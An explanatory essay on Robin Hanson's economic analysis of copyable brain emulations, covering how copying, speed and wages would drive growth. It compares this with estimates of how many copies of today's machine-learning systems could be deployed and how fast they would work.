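# Brain-Emulation Economies and the Argument from Copyable Workers

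## What a brain emulation is and how its economics came to be studied

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one. Novelists have long written about the idea, and philosophers have debated whether such a copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who previously spent nine years as a research programmer, studied what would happen to wages and growth if emulations could work for a living. He began publishing on the question in 1994 and extended his analysis over the next two decades. He argues that employers would copy good workers as often as they wanted, that wages would fall to roughly the cost of running one more copy, and that the economy would double in months or even weeks, compared with about fifteen years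 now.

Most of that reasoning concerns copying, and computers can copy any software. This includes machine-learning systems, which get their abilities from training on data rather than from a brain scan and which, unlike emulations, exist today. Such a system can run in as many places as there is hardware for it. It therefore matters whether each step of Hanson's argument depends on the software being modeled on a human brain or holds for any software that can do the work.

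### Copying a brain without understanding it

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined building an emulation in stages. (He then called an emulation an "upload"; he later preferred "em".) Researchers first learn to identify the brain's small units, which might be synapses, single cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has a limited set of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. For each kind of unit, researchers find a good enough rule for how its state changes in response to signals. Then they take one real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. A computer starts from that record and applies the rules repeatedly.

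In symbols, which are not Hanson's, the state of unit *i* a moment later is

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *f*ₖ(*s*ᵢ(*t*), *x*ᵢ(*t*)),

where *x*ᵢ stands for the signals arriving from connected units and *f*ₖ is the rule for units of kind *k*. The rules are general science, and laboratories need to find them only once. The starting states and the wiring belong to one person, and only a scan of that person's brain supplies them. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a conference talk, listed the requirements in the same spirit: fast parallel computers, scanning at fine spatial and chemical resolution, and good models of every type of brain cell.

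The model only has to respond to a given input with the same general sort of output as the original brain. Hanson thinks such a model must exist because ordinary physics is local and finite, and because brain states survive small disturbances. He mentions one dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who had suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity play a part in the brain. Hanson calls this "extremely unlikely" in a footnote but gives no argument. He concedes that the model may be hard to find, and that early emulations with errors in something like the hormonal regulation of emotion would probably go mad.

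In *Lillipution Uploads*, a post to an internet newsgroup on nanotechnology, Hanson (1992) collected three estimates of the computing power such a model would need to run a brain at ordinary speed. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle put the figure between 10¹² and 10¹⁶ instructions per second, the roboticist Hans Moravec at 10¹³, and a third author, Schwartz, at 10¹⁸. For his 1994 essay Hanson took 10¹⁵, with 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory. The highest of the three authors' figures is a million times the lowest. If computer prices halve every two years, an emulation would become affordable forty years later under the highest figure than under the lowest. The uncertainty also affects the wages Hanson predicts, because he expects them to fall towards a floor set by the cost of running an emulation.

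Hanson compared brain emulation to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of machine. Someone who wants to run an old arcade game on a laptop can write software that imitates the old chip, instruction by instruction. She must know exactly what each instruction does, but she doesn't need to know how the game works. Similarly, an emulation imitates the behaviour of the brain's small units, and this also reproduces the brain's larger organisation, which nobody understands well. The comparison is a good one, but it makes the project look easier than it is. Chip makers publish manuals for their instructions, while neuroscientists have to work out by experiment what the small units do and which features of a cell matter.

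A programmer who ports a game without understanding it cannot redesign it, and in the 2012 talk Hanson treats the early emulation as a black box for the same reason. Nobody can merge two copies that have diverged, or extract the part that handles music, so an employer has to use the whole mind.

In 1994 Hanson compared porting with writing an intelligent program from scratch, which he expected to be slow. Training is a third route, and it resembles porting in that the engineers end up with a working mind-like program they cannot fully explain. Peter McCluskey had already raised this possibility in the Extropians Digest (1993), the daily compilation of a mailing list where Hanson tried out many of his ideas. McCluskey thought that emulation and connectionism, the approach from which today's neural networks descend, were both likelier than classical design to produce the first artificial intelligences.

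Hanson left aside whether an emulation would feel anything. It must act as if it feels, because the original brain did, and behaviour is enough for a labour market. He thought an emulation could earn money by writing novels or doing mathematics, even with crude eyes and fingers.

### Some terms from economics

A machine *complements* a worker when it makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable, and *substitutes* for the worker when it does the worker's task. Hanson illustrates the difference with horses in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Carriages complemented horses by making them more valuable, whereas cars substituted for them, and demand for horses collapsed. Most machines so far have complemented human workers, and Hanson grants that the standard view in economics is that this will continue. The same machine can also do both. A computer that takes over a firm's bookkeeping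 substitutes for the bookkeeper and complements the sales staff, whose work is worth more when the accounts are right.

The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. Suppose two people in a sandwich shop make forty sandwiches an hour and three people make fifty-five. The third worker's marginal product is fifteen sandwiches an hour, and the owner will not pay that worker more than the fifteen sandwiches bring in after the cost of ingredients. If the three workers are interchangeable and shops compete for staff, that amount sets the wage for all of them. A fourth person at the same counter might add only eight sandwiches. The wage therefore depends on the number of workers as well as their skill, so a technology for copying workers would affect wages by increasing that number.

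*Doubling time* is how long a quantity takes to double at a steady rate of growth. Savings at seven per cent interest double in about ten years. In the 2012 talk, Hanson says that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years and that an economy of copyable workers might double every month. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply output by 4,096 in a year.

### The argument as a chain

With these terms the argument comes apart into five links.

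1. *Copying.* Whoever has one trained worker in software can make another, skills included, for the price of the hardware.
2. *Speed.* On faster or more plentiful hardware the same worker thinks faster than a person does.
3. *Whole jobs.* The copy does everything the job requires and not merely some of its tasks, so it substitutes for a human worker.
4. *Wages.* Copies keep entering a trade until pay there falls close to the subsistence wage, the lowest income on which a worker can keep working. For an emulation that is mainly the cost of hardware, energy, cooling and space.
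5. *Growth.* Factories can now turn out workers as quickly as they turn out machines, so output no longer waits for children to grow up and go through school.

Hanson's 1994 essay uses the example of a contract lawyer. If a copy of her could earn enough to repay a loan on its own hardware and still find life worth living, there is reason to make the copy, and then another. A few lawyers willing to keep copying themselves would be enough to lower the pay of every contract lawyer.

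Much of the argument depends on the third link. If software does only part of the work, it complements the people who do the rest and their pay can rise, which is roughly what has happened over the last two centuries. Speed is the most striking part of the argument, but it matters less than one would expect. In the chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) lists among the "myths" about growth the idea that fast-running minds would by themselves speed up the economy very much. The argument also doesn't need copies to be cleverer than people, since an emulation no better than the person scanned would be enough if it were cheap. When the sociologist and bioethicist James Hughes summarised the argument as a story about superior machines, Hanson objected that his main argument was about cost, in the exchange that became *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson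 and Hughes, 2007).

On Hanson's account, wealth can also rise while wages fall. People who own land, shares or loans to emulations gain as output grows, while people who own nothing except their ability to work lose nearly all their earning power. Hughes found that prospect frightening. He doubted that most people would feel secure in a world that no longer valued their labour, however large its total wealth, and he wanted redistribution at the centre of the scenario. Hanson answered that he was forecasting, not recommending. They disagree mostly about what to do if Hanson's chain of reasoning is correct.

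In his 2012 talk, Hanson separated the effects of copyable machines in general from those specific to brain emulations. He first considers "robots", by which he means any factory-made machines that can replace people in most of their work and whose contents can be copied digitally. He argues that robots in general would bring the population explosion, the collapse of wages and the economy that doubles every month or faster. He then turns to emulations, which add human particulars: the workers remember being human, they fall in love and gossip, and they descend from perhaps a few hundred people whom firms chose for their talent and diligence. By this division, the economic links in the chain hold for any copyable worker good enough to pass the third link. In 1994, however, emulation was Hanson's reason for believing that such a worker would arrive at all while human labour was still worth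 a great deal.

### Forerunners and later versions

Economists recognised that machines which directly replace labour could transform wages and population long before anyone thought of scanning brains. Hanson dates this recognition to 1821 at the latest, when the English political economist David Ricardo took up the effects of machinery. He also names John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief among the few prominent economists who forecast that machines would eventually take over most human work. On brain emulation itself, the 1994 essay cites a 1989 technical report on the large-scale analysis of neural structures, written by Merkle at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The report examined whether anyone could soon take a brain apart and record it. The essay also cites a fictional treatment, Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man* (1991).

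In 1992, Hanson had not yet concluded that copied brains would drive down wages. His newsgroup post of that May is mostly about bodies a quarter of an inch tall, and it mentions only in passing the "wrenching" economic, social and legal changes that copying would bring. He came closer in a message in the Extropians Digest of 17 July 1993, where he asked the list, whose members shared an interest in nanotechnology, cryonics and private law, what the biggest upcoming problems were. His own suggestions included world government, "upload copy overpopulation", "upload wage competition" and igniting the sun, but he did not explain the two upload problems.

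Moravec was circulating a related forecast in the same weeks. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec 1993) predicts that cheap, capable robots will displace human labour so broadly that the average working day would have to shrink to practically nothing to keep everyone usefully employed. Taxes on robot-run companies would pay for pensions, and the retirement age would gradually sink "towards birth". These robots are designed machines, not copies of people. They have no wages to bid down, and Moravec expects engineers to build them to enjoy serving.

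Hanson reviewed the chapter in the Extropians Digest on 25 July. He thought its economics was sloppier than its physics, and said that the same weakness in nearly all writing about the future was one reason he wanted to study the social sciences. People who took his advice to "diversify their labor assets", he wrote, need not end up poor when capital became far more productive than labour. The 1994 essay ends with the same advice. Moravec replied in the Digest the next day that plenty of people invest badly or have bad luck, and asked what was left for someone whose investments had failed and whose labour was "almost worthless". By then a thread titled "Wage Competition" was running, and one contributor was complaining of a Luddite streak in the list's talk about robots.

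The record therefore supports only a modest claim of originality for Hanson. The fear that machines could ruin wages was more than a century and a half old, and Moravec had written about the near-total displacement of human labour before Hanson's essay appeared. Hanson had raised the narrower idea of wage competition from copied brains on the list by July 1993, but someone there may well have voiced it earlier, since members traded such ideas daily and Hanson thanks both Moravec and the list in his essay. In March 1994 he added a mechanism by which one worker's decision to accept a copy leads, through loans and competition, to a wage near subsistence.

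The essay appeared in *Extropy*, a small magazine of the same circle, and contains almost no mathematics. Four years later, Hanson (1998) presented a formal model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, which he announced to the list on 30 September as an analysis of "uploads or AIs". The title soon changed to *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, and later writers often cite the paper as 2001. In 2008 Hanson brought the subject to a much wider readership of engineers with an article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

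*The Age of Em* appeared in June 2016, with an enlarged paperback two years later. It is by far the longest treatment of the subject and extends to cities, law, friendship and the cooling of buildings. Its premise is narrower than that of the 1998 paper, which models any machine intelligent enough to replace a worker and mentions emulation as one possible route. The book assumes that emulations arrive first, when other artificial intelligence is still less than halfway to human ability.

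## Copying a trained worker

Producing a contract lawyer takes about twenty-five years, because a child has to grow up, finish school and learn the law. If demand for contracts doubled next year, no amount of money could double the number of experienced lawyers in time. A firm that runs a good lawyer as software only has to buy more hardware to run more copies. In his 1994 essay, Hanson concluded that the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them, if someone would pay the factories. Copying also removes the protection that he thought slow human reproduction gives to incomes, since wealth per person has to rise once an economy grows faster than people can have children.

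Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the same idea into an equation for any AI system that can stand in for a worker:

d*L*/d*t* = *s f Y* / *c* − *δL*.

Here *L* is the number of workers, human and digital, and *Y* is the economy's output. The economy invests a share *s* of its output and spends a fraction *f* of that investment on digital workers, which cost *c* each. A fraction *δ* of the stock wears out every year. The equation has no term for births or schooling.

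The suggested value of *c*, the price of a digital worker, is about $15,000. This is the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²² a year, divided by the 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year that a dollar's worth of hardware delivered when the paper was written. Suppose an economy with an output of $30 trillion invests a fifth of it and puts a tenth of that investment into digital workers. It would spend $600 billion a year and gain 40 million workers a year, before allowing for wear, compared with an American labour force of about 165 million. The price depends on the software using computing as efficiently as a brain does and working as well as an average American, and nobody has shown either.

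### One large cost, then small ones

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson illustrated the costs with round numbers. The first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. He did not derive these figures, but software and medicines follow the same pattern. If the one-off cost is *F* and each copy costs *c*, the average cost of *n* copies is *F*/*n* + *c*. With *F* at $10 billion and *c* at $5,000, a thousand copies cost about $10 million each, a million cost $15,000 each, and a hundred million cost $5,100 each. Human training doesn't get cheaper this way, since every new lawyer has to go through law school.

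However, someone has to recover the one-off cost of training. In 1994 Hanson expected the owners of a costly skill to charge well above the cost of running one more copy, as software firms do. A family of copies might even decide centrally how many members to create, to keep the price up.

Copying also changes how employers train. They can train a few machines intensely and copy only the best. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson adds that employers would want trainees to differ widely from one another and workers to differ little. More variation among trainees raises the likely output of the best one. If trainees' output follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of a hundred will typically produce about 138. If the standard deviation is 30, the best will typically produce about 175. The employer can copy that trainee a million times, and her only expense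 for the other ninety-nine is their training.

Hanson also expects employers to copy whole teams. Where demand for some kind of labour is large, team members would start together, retire together and mostly socialise with one another. Much of what people know at work concerns particular colleagues, such as who checks the figures carefully and who needs reminding. That knowledge is useless to a copy placed among strangers, but it stays useful if the colleagues are copied too.

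In the economy Hanson's book describes, copies made for a single task do most of the work. He calls them "spurs". An emulation makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur stops running or retires by the end of the day. Many of the tasks take about an hour of the spur's own time. Hanson estimates that using spurs saves a factor of two or three, presumably because a permanent copy also needs hardware while it rests and sleeps. But the worker who made the spur doesn't retain what it learns.

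### The same costs in trained systems

Machine-learning systems already have this cost structure. Training sets a system's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Every instance uses the same weights, so adding an instance requires only the computing to run it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, lists xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

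Once a model is trained, its developer can run instances of it on the same computers. Hanson's brain scanners lack this advantage, because the equipment they use to take a brain apart cannot run the emulation. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as expecting that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model would be enough to run millions of instances of it.

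Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a 2021 essay on "digital people", who exist purely as software. It takes several of its points from Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Karnofsky grants that digital people might be poor substitutes in jobs that need a human body or a meeting in person. He thinks their numbers could still grow, because they could do everything needed to make more computers, including designing chips, directing robots in mines and factories, and improving solar panels. Those computers would then run more digital people. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Karnofsky for an earlier version of their argument about a fast-growing digital workforce. In their version the workers can be any kind of AI system, so the argument doesn't depend on brain scanning.

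### Counting the instances

How many workers could a developer actually run? Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried to answer this for one company in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* Their method comes down to a division:

worker-equivalents = computing available per day ÷ computing needed for one worker's day.

They measure both sides in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word long. The assumptions are these:

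1. *Hardware.* OpenAI has the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models. In this kind of work the chips reach between 5 and 30 per cent of their theoretical speed, which gives around 10²⁵ FLOP a day.
2. *Computing per token.* GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, uses somewhere between 50 and 300 billion of its weights for each token, at two FLOP per weight. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, OpenAI could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
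3. *A check against usage.* ChatGPT sends about 4 billion messages a day. If each message takes 4,000 tokens, and other companies' programs that call on the model add a quarter as much again, the total is 20 trillion. The authors settle on 19 trillion.
4. *Tokens in a working day.* People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million workers.

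A token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token's worth of human thought, so another conversion is based on how many tokens GPT-5 uses to do a person's work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had recorded how GPT-5 performed on software tasks that people had also done. On a task that takes a person an hour, the model typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

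Epoch AI combined the two conversions to get an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The conversion from tokens to working days seems to account for more of that range than the hardware does. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and Epoch AI warns against reading it as 7 million jobs. GPT-5 was much cheaper than a person for those tasks. An hour of debugging that would cost $50 to $100 from an engineer cost $1 to $10 from GPT-5.

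If emulating a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same chips, at 10²⁵ operations a day, could run a little over 100,000 emulations around the clock. The post describes this number as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 70 times as large. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million, and the post's abstract gives "tens of millions", so the estimate may have been revised without the comparison being updated. The gap is uncertain in any case, because nobody knows how much computation a brain emulation needs. Hanson collected estimates in 1992 that ranged from 10¹² to 10¹⁸ instructions a second. If one instruction counts as one operation, OpenAI's chips could run anything from about a hundred emulations to about a hundred million.

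A year later Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar estimate for the whole industry. They count agents, meaning instances that work through a task in many steps. They first calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips could be built with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, because that memory is the component in shortest supply. They then use tests of how many agents a chip can serve to estimate the total. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Slow construction of data centres could delay growth to these numbers.

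The capacity to run agents is also growing far faster than any human workforce could. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that this capacity grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that rate, it doubles about every five and a half months. According to a Russian-language report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index describes what the hardware should be able to do, and in a test with one real model, a GB300 delivered about half the calculated amount. The report adds that Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the change to Nvidia's latest generation of chips brought an unusually large gain.

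Hardware remains scarce despite this growth. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be rising much faster than the capacity to supply them. Hanson's 1994 limit therefore applies to trained systems too, since the number of copies depends on how quickly factories can build hardware and who will pay for it.

Actual deployments are much smaller than these estimates of capacity. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. That is about three times the combined workforce of all the leading AI developers, which Epoch AI had estimated at around 10,000 in late 2025. But the agents are not equivalent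 to 30,000 human researchers. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, which means that it completes most of a task while a person supervises, and none of the measured work runs without people.

### When the copies think alike

Hanson conceded in 1994 that a million copies of one worker are less useful than a million different workers in trades that depend on creativity. He thought sameness could be an advantage in other trades, because a firm with thousands of identical contract lawyers can build a reputation on any one of them. He also expected copies to try to differ from one another, and claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than those raised apart.

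A formula from statistics shows how much sameness can cost. Let *n* copies each estimate the same quantity, with errors of variance *σ*², and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two copies' errors. The average of their estimates has the variance

*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and averaging a hundred estimates cuts the variance to a hundredth of *σ*². If *ρ* is one half, the variance never falls below half of *σ*², so averaging the estimates of a million copies is no better than averaging those of two independent people. This correlation matters for forecasting, diagnosis or checking someone else's work, but hardly at all for answering a million customers who each have a different question.

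Trained systems may be more prone to shared mistakes than emulations. In *The Age of Em*, copies of about a thousand people earn most of the wages, so employers can mix copies of different people, and Hanson expects work teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking. A thousand instances of one model all have the same weights. A customer can give them different instructions and documents, but a mistake that comes from the weights may turn up in all of them.

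Even copies with varied ideas have to divide up their work. In a report that Epoch AI published in July 2026, Phil Trammell argues that this may limit progress in AI research once that research is automated. Millions of virtual researchers can only work as fast as someone can split a problem into parts and combine the results.

### Copies that age and copies that escape

Hanson worried that an emulation might go mad or lose its ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of its own experience. By 2016 he expected that old emulations would become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries. He proposed saving a backup while the mind was still young enough and making later copies from that. A trained model's weights do not wear out, but the model loses its market quickly. Epoch AI reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold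 a year since 2023, so a developer has little time to recover the cost of training.

Piracy threatens the investment in both cases, because a thief who takes one copy can make as many more as his hardware can run. It is even worse for the emulation, since the stolen copies could be enslaved. Hanson imagined this happening to millions of them in secret, and suggested that emulations might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in. They might also refuse to travel as data over a network.

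### Learning on the job

Every job differs a little from every other, and Hanson observed in 1994 that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. This is one of the limits he named, and it is especially awkward for trained systems. A copied lawyer knows contract law on her first morning, but she doesn't know which partner dislikes long memos or what a client agreed to last year. An emulation would learn these things as a person does, and the employer could then copy it again with the new knowledge included.

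A machine-learning system normally cannot improve in this way. Its weights stay fixed while an instance works, so what the instance experiences does not change the skills of the next one. The instance resembles a spur, except that a spur is copied from a worker who will go on learning. If a short-lived copy costs a half or a third as much as a lasting one, as in Hanson's numbers, the lasting copy is worth its price only where learning makes it two or three times as productive. Learning probably does not make that much difference in drafting standard contracts, but it well might in running a department, where so much depends on knowing the people and remembering past decisions. Whether instances that stop learning can replace workers who keep learning therefore depends largely on how many jobs resemble running a department.

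Written notes can replace some of this learning. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety and shared their findings in a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97 per cent of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked 800 hours in total, probably about ten times as long as the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. This is good evidence that instances can build on one another's discoveries within a project, although it comes from the company that sells the system and from a problem with a measurable score. Written notes would also miss much of what a new employee learns from colleagues, because it is never written down.

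Notes also take up hardware. More than 85 per cent of the tokens agents process on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, are text the system has already read, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Rereading costs far less than reading for the first time, but the text has to stay in memory, and Li and Bye identify memory as the bottleneck in producing the chips. An instance that carries a long record of its job therefore leaves room for fewer others.

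Trained systems might eventually learn faster than emulations. A million emulated copies of a lawyer would each learn different lessons, and nobody would know how to merge their minds. The developer of a trained system can in principle collect the experience of all its instances and train the next version on it. Until that version is ready, the instances have to rely on their notes. Denain and colleagues point out that if millions of digital workers could learn from their work and share the results, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. They present this as a possibility and do not estimate how likely it is.

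## Running workers faster than people

A firm with spare hardware can run a second copy of its lawyer, or it can use the same hardware to make the first copy think twice as fast. It has the second option because an emulation consists of a great many small calculations, one for each unit of the brain, and separate processors can do most of them at the same time. A processor that looks after a thousand units has to work through a thousand updates before simulated time can move on by one step. If a second processor takes over half of the units, the step takes half as long. Roughly,

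time per step = *N w* / (*P r*) + *d*.

Here *N* units each need *w* operations, *P* processors each perform *r* operations a second, and signals take time *d* to pass between processors. Adding processors shrinks only the first term. Once each processor handles a single unit, or *d* is the larger term, more hardware of the same kind adds hardly any speed.

### What speed costs

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed over a very wide range, because neurons are much slower than electronics. According to *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed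 10,000 of those switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulation would still run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson allows that expensive energy or cooling would lower this limit.

Hanson argues on his blog Overcoming Bias that, above the limit, each extra one per cent of speed adds more than one per cent to the cost, and that it may be impossible at any price to run anything faster than about a billion times human speed. Cost also stops being proportional to speed for very slow minds, because halving the speed halves the computing but not the memory, which eventually makes up most of the bill. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest worthwhile speed as one ten-billionth of a human's. Between these extremes, cost is proportional to speed, so an emulation that retires at one per cent of its working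 speed pays one per cent of its former rent.

The figure of a million is based on what circuits can do, and nobody has written the emulation program. Since each neuron receives signals from a great many others, a real emulation might spend most of its time moving data between processors. The gains would then stop much earlier because of the term *d*.

### From 260 times human speed to 1,000

In 1994 Hanson estimated what a fast emulation with a body might look like, using his figure of 10¹⁵ instructions a second to run a brain at human speed. He assumed that engineers could build the nanomechanical computers Eric Drexler had designed. The brain would then fit into the head of a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall. Small limbs can move back and forth faster than large ones, roughly in inverse proportion to their length. This body would be about 260 times shorter than a person, so it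 could move about 260 times faster and would need a brain that ran about 260 times faster too. That brain would do 260 days of human thinking in a day on about 16 watts, slightly less than the 20 or so a human brain uses. Hanson noted that the emulation would glow in air and might prefer to live under water. The power figure depends entirely on Drexler's computers, which don't exist.

Most of the emulations in *The Age of Em* work in virtual offices, where no physical body limits their speed. Hanson estimates that they typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, based on weighing two opposing pressures.

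Talking over a distance sets an upper limit. People react in about a tenth of a second and don't notice shorter delays. For a mind running *s* times faster than a person, a signal has to go out and come back in a tenth of a second divided by *s*. At the speed of light, the greatest distance at which conversation feels immediate is therefore

15,000 km / *s*.

At 16 times human speed, this gives roughly the 1,000 kilometres that Hanson mentions in a talk, and at 1,000 times it gives exactly the 15 kilometres in his chapter summaries. At a million times, it gives 15 metres. Keith Henson, who expected emulations to run about that fast, allowed a pause of two seconds and got 300 metres. He thought sexual competition would push everyone to the highest speed that physics permits. Hanson replied in *Henson On Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, that running a million times faster should cost a million times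 more, and that most emulations could not afford it.

The pace at which jobs change sets the lower limit on an emulation's speed. Hanson expects the emulation economy to double every month, and he assumes that skills go out of date at about the same rate. An emulation running at human speed would have to retrain constantly. At 1,000 times human speed, a month lasts about 83 years of the emulation's own time, which is long enough for a career, and its world would seem more stable to it than today's world seems to people.

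The lower limit would fall if emulations tolerated more change or the economy grew more slowly. People now work for about forty years in an economy that doubles every fifteen, so they live through nearly three doublings in a career. Emulations that tolerated as much change would need to run at only about 370 times human speed. If the economy doubled every year instead of every month, an emulation's whole career would fit into one doubling at 83 times human speed. In *Variations*, another chapter of the book, Hanson claims only that the common speed would be within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. He adds that it might slowly fall as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

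Only the upper limit on speed applies to other software, because the speed of light constrains a machine-learning system as much as an emulation. The lower limit comes from the need to fit a career into one doubling time of the economy, and a system whose weights stay fixed has no career.

### More workers or faster ones

If cost is proportional to speed, a thousand emulations at human speed need about the same hardware as one emulation at a thousand times human speed. They also do about the same amount of work, so Hanson doesn't expect speed by itself to add much to economic growth. The two options differ in when the work is finished.

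Suppose one firm has to draft 1,000 separate contracts, each of which takes a day, and another has to prove a theorem, which also takes 1,000 days of work. In the first 100 days of work on the proof, each result depends on the one before it. The other 900 days are spent checking cases, which any number of people can share once those results are complete.

| Staff | 1,000 contracts | The proof |
|---|---|---|
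| One worker at human speed | 1,000 days | 1,000 days |
| 1,000 workers at human speed | 1 day | about 101 days |
| One worker at 1,000 times human speed | 1 day | 1 day |

A million workers at human speed would still need just over 100 days for the proof. Computer scientists call the chain of dependent steps the critical path. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, describes its length as a limit that adding processors cannot remove. Faster workers can also do some tasks that are impossible for any number of slower ones. In one of Sandberg's examples, an airbag controller has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash.

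On these assumptions the fast worker is never slower than the crowd, but one reason to run a crowd anyway is that a single mind has to switch between tasks and will be less skilled at some of them than a specialist. Hanson thinks firms would accept these drawbacks where the parts of a job have to fit together closely, and would give all of a large, intricate program to one very fast emulation. He also expects emulations to sleep fast. Eight hours of sleep run at ten times the usual speed takes the same total computing, but the worker is away for only 48 minutes.

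The other reason is that some projects involve waiting that faster workers can't shorten. Imagine that the firm is developing a vaccine instead of proving a theorem, and that besides 1,000 days of work it needs 30 days for cell cultures to grow. One worker at 100 times human speed finishes in 40 days. Running the worker at 1,000 times human speed takes ten times as much hardware and shortens the project to 31 days.

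Hanson predicted in 1994 that early emulations running much faster than people would spend much of their time waiting, because most of their colleagues would be human and most of the physical processes they managed would run at a pace that suits people. If a colleague takes one minute to answer a question, an emulation at 1,000 times human speed waits for nearly 17 hours of its own time. The firm could let another worker use the hardware in the meantime, but it would have paid for speed it could seldom use. Hanson therefore expected the first emulations to run near human speed, and much faster communities to be profitable only once emulations mostly dealt with one another.

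People expect the most from faster workers in research. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson responds to the claim that a million excellent researchers, each running a million times faster than a person, could do three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. He says they would cost as much as a trillion emulations at human speed, which only an enormous economy could afford. He adds that research progress seems to grow with something like the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many would make only ten times the progress. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast, Epoch After Hours, goes further and doubts that adding more people at the same moment can increase progress without limit, comparing it to crowding engineers around one assembly line.

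Hanson applies his conclusion to speed as well as number, but the square root it relies on comes from counting researchers. If a whole field thought twice as fast, its members could make the same discoveries in the same order in half the time, except where they had to wait for an experiment. His point about cost is stronger, as is his point that most innovation happens outside formal research, where faster laboratories help little.

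### How fast machine-learning systems work

A language model's output is itself a critical path, because the model normally needs each token before it can write the next. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in the summer of 2026, writes 52.8 tokens a second. That is about 2,400 words a minute, or about six times the 380 that Epoch AI used as the speed of human thought.

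The model doesn't necessarily do a job six times faster, because a model that needs far more words than a person to reach the same result loses much of its speed advantage. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software work that takes a person an hour. Writing that many tokens at Opus 5's rate would take between half an hour and more than five hours. This calculation mixes two models, and GPT-5 probably read some of those tokens instead of writing them, which is much quicker.

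Customers can also pay for speed through Anthropic's "fast mode", which runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster. When it came out for Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026, it cost $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal $25 (Willison, 2026). The ratio was the same for long inputs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By August, fast mode for Opus 5 cost twice the standard price. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* lists fast output at $50 per million tokens, and *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) lists standard output at $25, or half that for customers who can wait for a batch.

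Twice the price for up to 2.5 times the speed is slightly better than Hanson's proportional rule, and six times the price was much worse. But these are prices rather than costs, so Anthropic may have accepted a smaller margin. They also cover only a very small part of the range over which Hanson expects the rule to hold. His case for a million-fold gain depends on replacing slow neurons with fast circuits, which machine-learning systems already use. Better chips may well make these systems much faster, but the comparison with neurons gives no reason to expect a factor of a million.

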